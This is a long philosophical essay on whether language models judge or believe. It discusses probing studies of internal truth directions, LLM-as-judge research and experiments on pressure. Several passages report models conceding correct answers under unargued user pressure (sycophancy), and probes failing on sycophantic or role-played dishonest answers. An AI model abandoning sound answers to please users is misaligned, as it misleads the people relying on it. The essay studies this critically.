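Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) answers a related argument based on work by the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton holds that we have a belief only if we ought to change it when we meet strong evidence against it, and that we ought to do only what we are able to do. A model that can't learn after training would therefore have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, and often answer better after seeing a few examples of the kind of answer the user wants. Models lose what they have learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. Helton's argument might still show that what the weights store permanently isn't belief, while allowing that a model has beliefs as it processes a text.

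These replies show that a model can behave as a committed speaker would. Brandom means more by commitment than behaviour, because someone who has made a commitment is bound by it even if she ignores it. Fenoglio's objection that nobody can hold a model responsible would count against judging only if judging required other people. The detective who tells nobody his verdict has still judged, although nobody knows what to hold him to. He is bound by the evidence, since he would be wrong to keep his verdict if the suspect turned out to have been abroad. On this view, the question is whether a model gives up a verdict for good reasons or merely because the user disapproves.

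### The argument from stakes

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from what he calls reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel. He builds on John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. We can set out his argument as follows:

1. To judge that something is so, one must hold one's own representation of the world answerable to the world itself.
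2. Doing this requires caring how the world is.
3. A language model doesn't care about anything.
4. So a language model only reckons.

A traveller who judges that there is a bridge ahead cares whether the bridge on her map is actually there. A route-planning program can process the map symbol correctly, but it doesn't care whether anyone can cross the river.

One objection is that we judge many things we don't care about, such as that the wallpaper in a waiting room is green. Smith could answer that we care about getting things right in general, even when the topic bores us. If someone points out that a green lampshade is colouring the light, we take the judgement back. But this answer makes it less clear what caring is. If it is a feeling, the argument depends on whether models have experiences. If it is a readiness to let the world correct us, models seem to have some of it. A model that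 writes software can run the program, find that a test fails and revise its view of what was wrong. Smith might say that this is still reckoning because the failure doesn't matter to the model. He would then need to explain why readiness to accept correction isn't enough for judgement, and we can't learn this from people, because those who are ready to accept correction usually also care about the outcome.

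Stakes also matter for a practical reason. One way to find out what people really believe is to give them something to lose. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme based on the Brier score, in which someone announces a probability *x* for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her actual degree of belief is *p*, she expects to receive

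*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²),

which is highest when *x* = *p*. Someone who is 70 per cent confident expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7, but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. We can describe this scheme to a model, but we can't pay it, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money even if it had a bank account. So a standard method for separating what people believe from what they say doesn't work on models. It doesn't follow that there is nothing to separate.

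Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that none of the other ways to measure a model's confidence is reliable. If we ask a model how confident it is, chance affects which number it writes. If we ask the question many times and count the answers, the result depends on settings that the user controls. If we read off the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", it is unclear how to get from the probability of a word to a degree of belief in what the word would be used to claim.

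### The argument from the missing middle

Frege's distinctions suggest an argument that mentions neither responsibility nor caring:

1. Anyone who judges can accept a claim without saying it, and say it without accepting it.
2. In a language model, nothing corresponds to accepting a claim apart from emitting the words.
3. So a language model doesn't judge.

The first step seems right, as the detective and the actor show. People sometimes repeat the redescription fallacy by supporting the second step on the grounds that a model's only task is to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving offspring, yet people track the truth about many things. A network might likewise track which sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

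They therefore propose looking inside the model. What they hope to find is a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or gives it some level of confidence, where the model then uses the tag to work out what to write. They set four conditions for calling such an internal state belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly match the truth on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as which country Paris is in.
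- Coherence: it should give the same verdict on sentences that mean the same, opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, and sensible verdicts on combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its output, in the way that a belief would guide it.

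Each condition is a matter of degree, and a state that meets only one or two may have little to do with belief. To test for accuracy, researchers need sentences whose truth is beyond dispute. But such sentences usually share other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may learn one of those instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023 on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

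Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. However, an internal state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as one that tracked what is true.

Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly for convenience. If a model tracked the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another, they would still say that it has beliefs in some sense. But researchers couldn't use what they had learned about cities to find out what the model believed about numbers.

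Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the state was guiding its advice. This test is harder than the similar one for grammatical number, because we don't know in general what a model will do with a belief. For example, a model trying to deceive us would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would be very different from an honest model's.

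A belief-like state wouldn't quite be a judgement, because judging is an act that happens at a particular time. Training may have left a model with a state that marks "Paris is in France" as true, just as most of us believe this without remembering when we settled it. But such a state would be a serious candidate for the missing middle, since the model could have it without writing the sentence.

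### What researchers have found in the middle

Much of the research looks for a truth direction, a direction in a model's activation space along which true and false statements separate. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that only some models have a consistent truth direction. More capable models had stronger ones, particularly when the statements contained negations.

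Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 32-layer model they examined most closely, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the probes labelled true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early probes seem to have been measuring something closer to whether a city and a country belong together than to whether the whole sentence is true. A researcher who examined a single layer could therefore conclude either that the model has a coherent representation of truth or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

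Truth directions were most reliable when the model only had to recall facts. They appeared later, and converged less on a stable direction, when it had to work something out, as with "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". This matters for judging because the model has to settle these statements rather than remember them. However, the models had to do this work internally while reading the statement. A model that writes out its steps could store the intermediate results in the text, and might represent the truth of the final statement more clearly.

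Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction considerably and can help probes generalise to other factual statements. An instruction changes the activations in many ways, so this result does not show that the model has moved from considering a thought to judging it, a distinction Frege drew. A model preparing to write "correct" or "incorrect" may differ from one that merely reads the sentence, even if it has not accepted or rejected anything.

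Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic or within a work of fiction, along with statements about ethical and unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but almost completely failed on answers the researchers call sycophantic lies, with an AUC of about 0.55. To collect these answers, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after introducing the user as an expert who favoured a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer.

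One explanation is that the model still accepted its first answer and the probe missed this. But "lie" may be the wrong word, since it can be reasonable to change an answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate in the subject. If the model had changed its mind, a probe for what it accepts should find no conflict with its new answer. A probe trained on these cases could identify them, so the activations did differ somehow, but the difference might concern agreeing with the user rather than accepting one thing and saying another.

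When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the types of statement together, including the sycophantic answers, it found directions that worked for all of them. To test whether a model uses such directions, they shifted the activations of a smaller model, Llama-8B, and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the right answer to the probability it gave a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Shifting the activations along directions specific to one type of statement raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while shifting them along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The direction that best met the uniformity condition therefore did worse on the test of use than most of the specific ones, although the direction specific to sycophantic answers lowered the ratio even more. The effects were small and rarely changed which answer the model favoured. The test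 also used only factual questions, while the general direction partly reflected sycophancy.

These results make it hard to deny that something in a model corresponds to accepting a claim, apart from emitting it. Laubrock's base models add to this evidence, since their activations encoded whether negated statements were true even when their answers got them wrong. But researchers seem to have found several overlapping signals rather than a single mark of acceptance, and there is still little evidence that models use these signals as we use beliefs.

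### The case for beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly all theories of belief require some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think the evidence that language models have such representations is strong. Besides the Othello network and similar cases, they cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that matched names for shades of red with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then work out codes for shades of blue, although it had been trained only on text. This suggests that it had learned how the colours relate to one another.

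In another experiment, Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether objects in short stories counted as mops or pencils. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's structure and how it was used than to why it was made. Musker and Pavlick are wary of concluding that the model has an internal account of what makes something a mop. Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to draw that conclusion because other studies have found internal structure of this kind in models.

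Dispositions to act are harder to establish. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does, whatever is happening inside it. On this view a system without desires would have no beliefs, because to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The argument from stakes can then rest on goals rather than feelings. The best evidence of goals comes from coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. They divide a task into parts, write a plan, test the result and try something else when it fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants the test to pass.

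Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons to doubt that models have beliefs and desires. A model's goals come from the user's instructions, it starts each session without memories, and training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of aims. The first reason isn't very persuasive, because an accountant whose employer sets all her tasks still has beliefs about the accounts. They consider instability the most serious objection. If a slight change in wording leads a model to behave quite differently, it is hard to see it as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. They conclude that models have representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires.

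### Who would be judging?

If a language model judges, we still have to say what the judge is. The network of weights is the obvious candidate, but the same network may be answering thousands of people at once, and it may tell one person that an argument is circular and another that the same argument is sound. If the network is the judge, it repeatedly contradicts itself without detecting the contradictions.

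One of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies to the problem of instability is that each conversation produces a different agent. An agent that plays chess with us has the goal of winning and no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote yesterday. If two conversations reach opposite verdicts, then two agents disagree, as two people might. This reply needs an independent reason for drawing the line between agents there, because otherwise it could excuse any inconsistency. If a politician supported a tax on Monday and opposed it on Tuesday, we wouldn't accept that Monday's politician was someone else. There is such a reason for conversations, because what the model said earlier in a conversation can affect what it says later, but can't affect a separate conversation unless someone passes it on.

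This reply doesn't help when the verdict changes within a conversation, or when a user regenerates an answer and gets the opposite one. Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply might help. They suggest that a model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. This second reply requires the middle that, according to the third argument, is missing. Without it, the model would have no belief for its answer to differ from.

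The judge might instead be the character that the model plays. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, often that of a helpful assistant. Sherlock Holmes judges that Dr Watson has been in Afghanistan, but only in the story, and nobody has to defend the verdict. If an assistant's verdicts are like that, the model is like Frege's actor, who asserts nothing when he says on stage that the house is on fire. The comparison is inexact because the actor knows there is no fire and could say so after the play, whereas it is unclear whether a model has a view of its own behind the roles it plays.

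If the network held a view separate from its role, we might expect a signal of the truth to remain when researchers tell it to lie. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which probes followed the answer that the model had been told to give. In their own experiment, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects false statements from that role, so they counted true statements as lies. A probe that tracked honesty towards the user should have sorted the statements correctly, while one that tracked truth should have sorted them the wrong way round. The probes trained on ordinary statements did neither, and their AUC of about 0.55 was close to chance.

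The conversation is perhaps the best of the three candidates, because a verdict given there can be challenged and then upheld or withdrawn. But people who ask whether ChatGPT thinks an argument is circular usually want to know what it would tell anyone who asked, and a verdict reached in one conversation doesn't settle that.

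## Language models as evaluators: what the studies found

People already rely on language models to mark essays, rank answers written by other models and rate how trustworthy websites are. Users normally check such a system by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. But evaluators can agree often without sharing a standard, so agreement does not show that the model applies the experts' standard. A teacher who marks essays on their arguments and a colleague who marks them on their length will give similar marks if the pupils who argue well also write more.

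### Rating news websites

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for a mismatch of this kind in ratings of news websites. They used 2,286 English-language sites, of which the company NewsGuard had rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. NewsGuard's analysts follow set criteria on accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. The researchers gave the text of each homepage to six models from 2024 and early 2025: two versions of Llama (3.1 405B and 4 Maverick), GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They asked each model whether the outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable" or giving examples.

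The models correctly rejected between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable outlets. They did less well with the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 per cent of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. The results were similar when the models were compared with another organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, which had rated 916 of the sites. The models often agreed with more than 90 per cent of its ratings of low or high credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

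GPT-4o mini can therefore discriminate between the two kinds of outlet, but it is biased towards "unreliable". The formulas for sensitivity and bias give a *d'* of at least 1.5 and a *c* of −0.28 or lower. The bias may be partly because a homepage doesn't show everything NewsGuard's analysts consider, such as how an outlet corrects its mistakes.

Models can also differ from one another in how harshly they rate. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of evaluating generative AI in global health, GPT-5 was much harsher than human evaluators and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more lenient, with odds ratios of 0.33 and 5.81. If a person had a 50 per cent chance of rating a response above a certain mark, those ratios imply a chance of about 25 per cent for GPT-5 and 85 per cent for Gemini. Claude came closest to the human evaluators, with a ratio of 0.88, but the estimate was too uncertain to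 count as equivalent. Severity alone doesn't show that a model applies different criteria for quality, since a strict examiner and a lenient one may rank the candidates in the same order.

### Reputations and keywords

Loru and colleagues doubt that the models reach their verdicts as experts do, partly because the models did nearly as well without the homepages. The researchers measured agreement with the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When they gave the models only the web address, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models seem to have relied heavily on what they already associated with the outlet.

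This is weaker evidence against judgment than it may seem. A media scholar can say whether a well-known newspaper is reliable without opening its website, because she has been reading it for years. The newspaper's record may even be better evidence than today's homepage. The experiment doesn't show whether a model's associations come from an outlet's record, from what other people say about it, or from published ratings like those the researchers used to score the answers.

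The researchers also had each model list keywords explaining its rating and keywords from the homepage that had influenced the rating. For outlets rated reliable, the models' keywords often referred to neutrality and transparency, and two models' keywords emphasised local news. For outlets rated unreliable, common explanations were "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the words from the homepage included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that summarised the homepages were much the same for both groups, so the outlets seem to have covered similar topics in different ways.

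These lists are only indirect evidence of how the models reached their ratings. "Misinformation" restates the verdict without explaining it. "Trump" could be a cue, but the models produced the keywords alongside the ratings, and the researchers did not test whether removing the word from a homepage changed its rating.

More worryingly, among the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than those in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues attribute this to extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occurring together in the training data, rather than to partisan preferences. If they are right, the models relied on this association, which is unfair to honest right-leaning newspapers.

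### From different cues to no judgment

The models may have been judging even if they relied on word associations, because experts rely on cues too. NewsGuard's analysts consider whether a site discloses its owners, although disclosure doesn't reliably show whether a site is honest. A doctor who sees that a patient's skin is yellow may suspect liver trouble, but she will reconsider if she learns that the patient has been eating a lot of carrots.

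We therefore learn more from whether an evaluator drops a misleading cue than from whether it uses cues at all. The political pattern suggests that the models often failed to drop one. But the researchers didn't test whether a model would change its rating of an outlet after being told that partisan vocabulary was misleading in that case. A biased rating can still be a judgment, as when a reader unfairly distrusts every right-wing newspaper.

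Loru and colleagues also compared models with people who followed the same procedure. Fifty native Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Each then rated six Italian news sites after browsing each site's homepage and up to two articles. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps and gave verdicts on 27 of the sites.

People and agents almost always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, while the agents consistently ranked transparency about ownership in their top three. Loru and colleagues suggest that people chose accuracy because they were thinking about the content, and the models because of word patterns learned in training. The results do little to support this contrast. The participants' ratings showed no meaningful agreement with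 NewsGuard's, and the agents gave more weight to ownership transparency, which professional fact-checkers use as a criterion. Loru and colleagues also say that human evaluators often rely on surface cues and intuition, and if that ruled out judgment, many of the participants wouldn't have been judging either.

The agents were not good evaluators here. They rejected all the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but they also rejected 77 per cent of the sites that the participants trusted, so the first result is little evidence that they could tell reliable sites from unreliable ones.

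### "Epistemia" and the seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues introduce the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) develops the idea by comparing chatbots with search engines, which return several documents and leave the reader to decide which to trust. A chatbot gives a single fluent answer, so its user can feel that she knows something without having checked it.

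The term combines a claim about users with a claim about models, and either could be true without the other. One of the researchers states the claim about models bluntly in Scientific American: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." Even if a chatbot judges nothing, a user who checks everything it tells her has no illusion of knowledge. And someone who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis without asking for reasons has an answer she didn't work out herself, even though the doctor used judgment.

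To support that claim, Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide judgment into seven stages and find a "fault line" between people and models at each:

- Grounding: people start from perception and social contact, models from text.
- Parsing: people make sense of a situation, while models split a string into tokens.
- Experience: people draw on memories and learned concepts, models on patterns in vectors.
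- Motivation: people have emotions and goals, where models have only statistical inference.
- Causal reasoning: people reason about what causes what, while models combine pieces of text.
- Metacognition: people can notice that they are unsure, while models answer with forced confidence.
- Value: people judge in the light of what matters to them, while models make a probabilistic prediction.

Some of these comparisons are uneven. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a model reading a transcript may miss sarcasm that anyone in the room would have heard in the speaker's voice, but a person reading only the transcript wouldn't hear the voice either. They also compare human perception with tokenization, which is only the first step in a model's processing.

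*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. The comparison includes a person's body, society and institutions, but only the part of the AI system that generates text, so much of the difference between them is built into the premises. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss models that can search documents or use tools, but argue that these additions make a system more convincing rather than more knowledgeable. That seems too quick, because a model that opens a newspaper's corrections page gains new evidence, even if it then handles that evidence badly.

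Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, where the nodes are tokens and the edges are weighted by the probability of moving from one token to the next. They infer that nothing inside a model distinguishes true continuations from false ones, since it draws both from the same distribution. This inference resembles the redescription fallacy, because describing generation as a random walk does not explain how the network computes the probabilities. It also conflicts with the research on truth directions.

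### Weighing arguments or counting votes

Models that evaluate arguments may also respond to how many others accept the conclusion. This matters in multi-agent debate, where several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and try to agree. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), it is hard to tell whether debate improves answers because the models weigh arguments or because it pools independent answers. If five models each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 68 per cent of the time without any model evaluating an argument.

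Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, argue that such debates tend to turn into majority voting, and that the growing transcript further obscures each model's own judgement. Their method keeps only the best-supported rationale for each answer. If four debaters choose A and one chooses B, the model that decides between them is given one case for A and one for B, so it can't side with the majority by counting votes.

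With this method, Wang and colleagues found that plausible misinformation easily misled models on questions of knowledge. On reasoning tasks, the models showed some ability to tell valid reasoning from plausible errors, but it was fragile under pressure. This difference may arise because we can find a faulty step in a proof by checking the proof, but to judge a confident claim that a treaty dates from 1654, we have to know the date already. A model that fails on questions of knowledge may therefore not know the facts, rather than be bad at evaluating arguments.

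Even with the vote count removed, a model might still favour one rationale because it is longer or comes first. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* mentions both among the known biases of models that act as judges, along with a tendency to agree with others.

### Order, wording and pressure

Researchers can test whether position affects a model's verdict by swapping the options. If the model prefers the same essay in both orders, position didn't determine its choice. Repeating the original prompt wouldn't test this, because a model that always picks the first essay would give the same answer every time. The effect of position was extreme for one base model in Laubrock's study. Rewording the prompt can expose other biases, such as the preference for the word "No" that Dong and colleagues found.

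A user can also press a model to change its verdict without giving a reason. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of six older models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, fell from 60.4 to 54.2 per cent when the pressure favoured false answers. Models that write a chain of thought gave in 17.3 per cent of the time and the others 21.5 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

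Such figures don't show whether a model that resists pressure would also resist a correct user, so Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested pressure from both correct and incorrect users. They asked seven models questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way four times. A simulated user then pushed the model to change its answer, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or named a textbook, but never gave an argument.

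The models differed greatly in how often they gave up correct answers under pressure. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 96 to 100 per cent of conversations, depending on the type of pressure. Three small Ministral models did so in 53 to 81 per cent, and the two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, in at most 25 per cent. When only asked to double-check, Llama changed 4 per cent of its correct answers, so the pressure caused most of its changes.

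Basta and colleagues used *d'* to measure how well models distinguished correct users from mistaken ones, counting a concession to a correct user as a hit and a concession to a mistaken one as a false alarm. The GPT-6 models scored 1.5 to 1.8, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Ministral models scored less than 0.9. Llama conceded too often for a reliable estimate. Naming a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling correct users from mistaken ones. More forceful wording generally had little effect, but it made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede.

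Since the users gave no arguments, the GPT-6 models may have distinguished the users who were right from those who were wrong by working through the question again. Or the models may have been less confident in their wrong answers, and so given them up more easily whatever the user proposed. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model got wrong may differ in difficulty from those it got right. Testing how readily a model gives up one wrong answer when a user proposes another wrong answer would help to decide between these explanations.

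The researchers also tried telling three of the models to change an answer only for a reason that was still sound after re-examination. Llama then changed its answers much less often. When users claimed authority, the rate at which it gave way to mistaken users fell from 97 to 11 per cent. But it also accepted only 38 per cent of corrections from users who were right, down from 99.

A verdict that stays the same under pressure is therefore not always a sign of good judgment. A printed answer key stays the same even when someone points out a misprint. Stability shows only that a verdict doesn't depend on whatever the tester changed. The argument from commitment requires verdicts to be answerable to reasons, so a verdict must also change when someone offers a good reason to change it. A stable verdict can also rest on a shortcut. For example, a model that marks newspapers down for leaning right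 may reject the same ones however we phrase the question.

A model's tendency to give way under pressure can also vary with the task. In a second experiment, the same models acted as customer-service agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer in the first experiment, never changed an address without that confirmation in 960 conversations. In this task it had an explicit rule and a clear fact to apply it to, which people usually don't provide when they ask whether an essay is any good.

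### Producing and evaluating

It seems natural to expect that a model that writes good answers can also recognise them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argued that this expectation comes from our experience of people, who usually have to understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it. Models learn to produce such work directly. The hypothesis compares a model with people who are equally good at producing answers to a task *t*:

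*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

Here *g* measures how well a person or model produces answers, *u* measures how well they understand such answers, and ε is a reasonably large margin. In other words, people who write as well as the model should understand what they write considerably better than the model does.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. The models either wrote a response or picked the correct one from several. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at picking. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 picked correctly every time when the wrong options were obviously off-topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. Guessing would have done better unless each question had more than five options,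 so something about the wrong summaries seems to have led GPT-4 to pick them.

The researchers also asked models questions about their own output. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house but, when asked about it, said that they had sketched only one design. The comparison with people is less reliable here, because the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

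Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, seem to report the opposite. They tested 14 models on three kinds of task and found that many were better at judging a response than at producing one. In the first task, models either answered a question with a false presupposition, such as "How old is the current king of France?", or judged whether an answer accepted the presupposition. In the second, they either chose between words such as "a" and "the" or judged whether a sentence used the right one. For example, "a sun" is odd when there is only one. In the third, they either completed a logical conclusion with a colour word or judged whether a conclusion followed.

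| Task | Model | Correct when judging | Correct when producing | Expected from guessing when judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions | Mistral 7B | 33% | 2% | 33% |
| False presuppositions | GPT-4o | 78% | 84% | 33% |
| Choice of word | Qwen-3 14B | 98% | 42% | 50% |
| Choice of word | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% | 50% |
| Deduction | Llama 8B | 51% | 3% | 50% |
| Deduction | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 69% | 50% |

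Some of the advantage in judging probably comes from the form of the tasks. Mistral chose among three labels when it judged answers to questions with false presuppositions, so guessing would have given it the same score. The prompt also stated the presupposition, which the model had to identify without help when it answered the question. In the deduction task, only GPT-5 judged much better than a coin toss. Qwen-3 14B scored zero at producing conclusions because none of its outputs followed the required format, so that score does not measure its logical ability.

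The word-choice task is a fairer comparison, because guessing scores 50 per cent in both roles. Ten of the 14 models did better at judging than at choosing, though GPT-4.1 did so by only two points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but were less accurate when they judged sentences. They may have applied a different standard from the researchers', since a sentence with the wrong article can still seem appropriate if the only test is clarity.

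The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things. Suppose a model and a group of people both write acceptable answers 80 per cent of the time, but the model recognises acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time and the people 95 per cent. The model is then better at judging than at writing, as Sieker and Zarrieß often found, but worse at judging than people who write equally well, as the 2023 hypothesis predicts. The 2023 study similarly found that models were more accurate at picking out the right image than at producing one, but less accurate than people at picking it out.

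Sieker and Zarrieß did not compare their models with people on the same tasks, so their results can't show whether the models' judging falls short in this way. They note that people usually understand language better than they produce it, and that children typically understand words and forms before they can use them. A model that judged language better than it produced it would resemble people in that respect.

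The choice of tasks also affects whether producing or picking a response looks harder. In the 2023 study, a written response counted as correct if human raters found it acceptable, and an open-ended task has many acceptable responses. To pick a response, a model had to find the one correct option among alternatives that could be very close to it. In the word-choice task, a model had to produce one particular word, and many models tended to choose "a" even where "the" was right.

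GPT-4o chose the right word for 64.4 per cent of the sentences it judged correctly, but for all of the few it misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a mistake may interfere with avoiding it. A simpler explanation may be that most of the misjudged sentences called for "a", which GPT-4o habitually writes anyway.

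## Articulating: what putting something into words shows

To articulate is to put a rule, a reason or a verdict into apt words, as a teacher does when she adds a comment explaining an essay's low mark. Language models write such comments easily, and a good comment makes the mark look well judged. A model may comment on the essay, for example that the argument assumes its conclusion, or on how it marked the essay, for example that it compared the conclusion with each premise. A marker can be right about the essay and wrong about how they reached that judgment.

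### Ryle's regress

It is tempting to think that anyone who does something intelligently is following a rule that she could state. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked this idea in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consult a rule about how to do it.
2. People can consult rules well or badly. A chess player may think of a sound rule that has no bearing on her position.
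3. So to consult the rule intelligently, she must first consult another rule, about which rules to consult.
4. The same goes for that rule and for every further one, so she never gets to make an intelligent move.

Since people do make intelligent moves, the supposition is false. Kant's regress was about telling whether a case falls under a rule, while Ryle's is about what makes an action intelligent. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is so. He thought a boy might learn chess by watching games and play correctly without ever having heard the rules.

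Intellectualists reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's 2001 paper *Knowing How*, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of moving is a way for her to ride it. This view escapes the regress because people can act on knowledge without consulting it. Carl Ginet had pointed out that a man who turns a doorknob uses his knowledge that this opens the door without first reciting the fact to himself. Stanley and Williamson add that the cyclist must know the way of riding in a practical manner, since a non-cyclist could watch her and also know that this is a way to ride. Critics suspect that knowing it "in a practical manner" is just the ability that the account was supposed to explain.

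Both sides of the dispute can accept that people know how to do things they can't describe. Even if the cyclist's knowledge is knowledge of a fact, she may be able to express it only by getting on the bicycle and saying "like this". A model's failure to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the corresponding ability.

### Where saying and doing come apart

Chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks into males and females very quickly, can put at least part of their skill into words, although many learned it by practice. Philosophers often use them as an example of people who have no idea how they do something, but that story is exaggerated. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar used a veteran sexer's knowledge to write short instructions about the shapes to look for. After reading them, people with no experience sorted a set of photographs about as well as professionals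 did.

Blindsight is a clearer case. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a patient known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. When they made him guess, he could point to lights in that area and tell horizontal from vertical lines far more accurately than chance. D.B. insisted he had only been guessing and was surprised to hear how well he had done.

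People also give fluent explanations of things they have no access to. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

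Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging. Many soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, only slightly less than a third said that his hint had helped.

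Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons often rely on common ideas about why someone would prefer a pair of stockings, rather than looking inwards. An outsider who had only heard about the experiment would suggest the same reasons. Such reports are accurate when the common idea happens to be right. But if people tend to favour whatever they examine last, the pair on the right may really have seemed finer to the shoppers, who were wrong about why.

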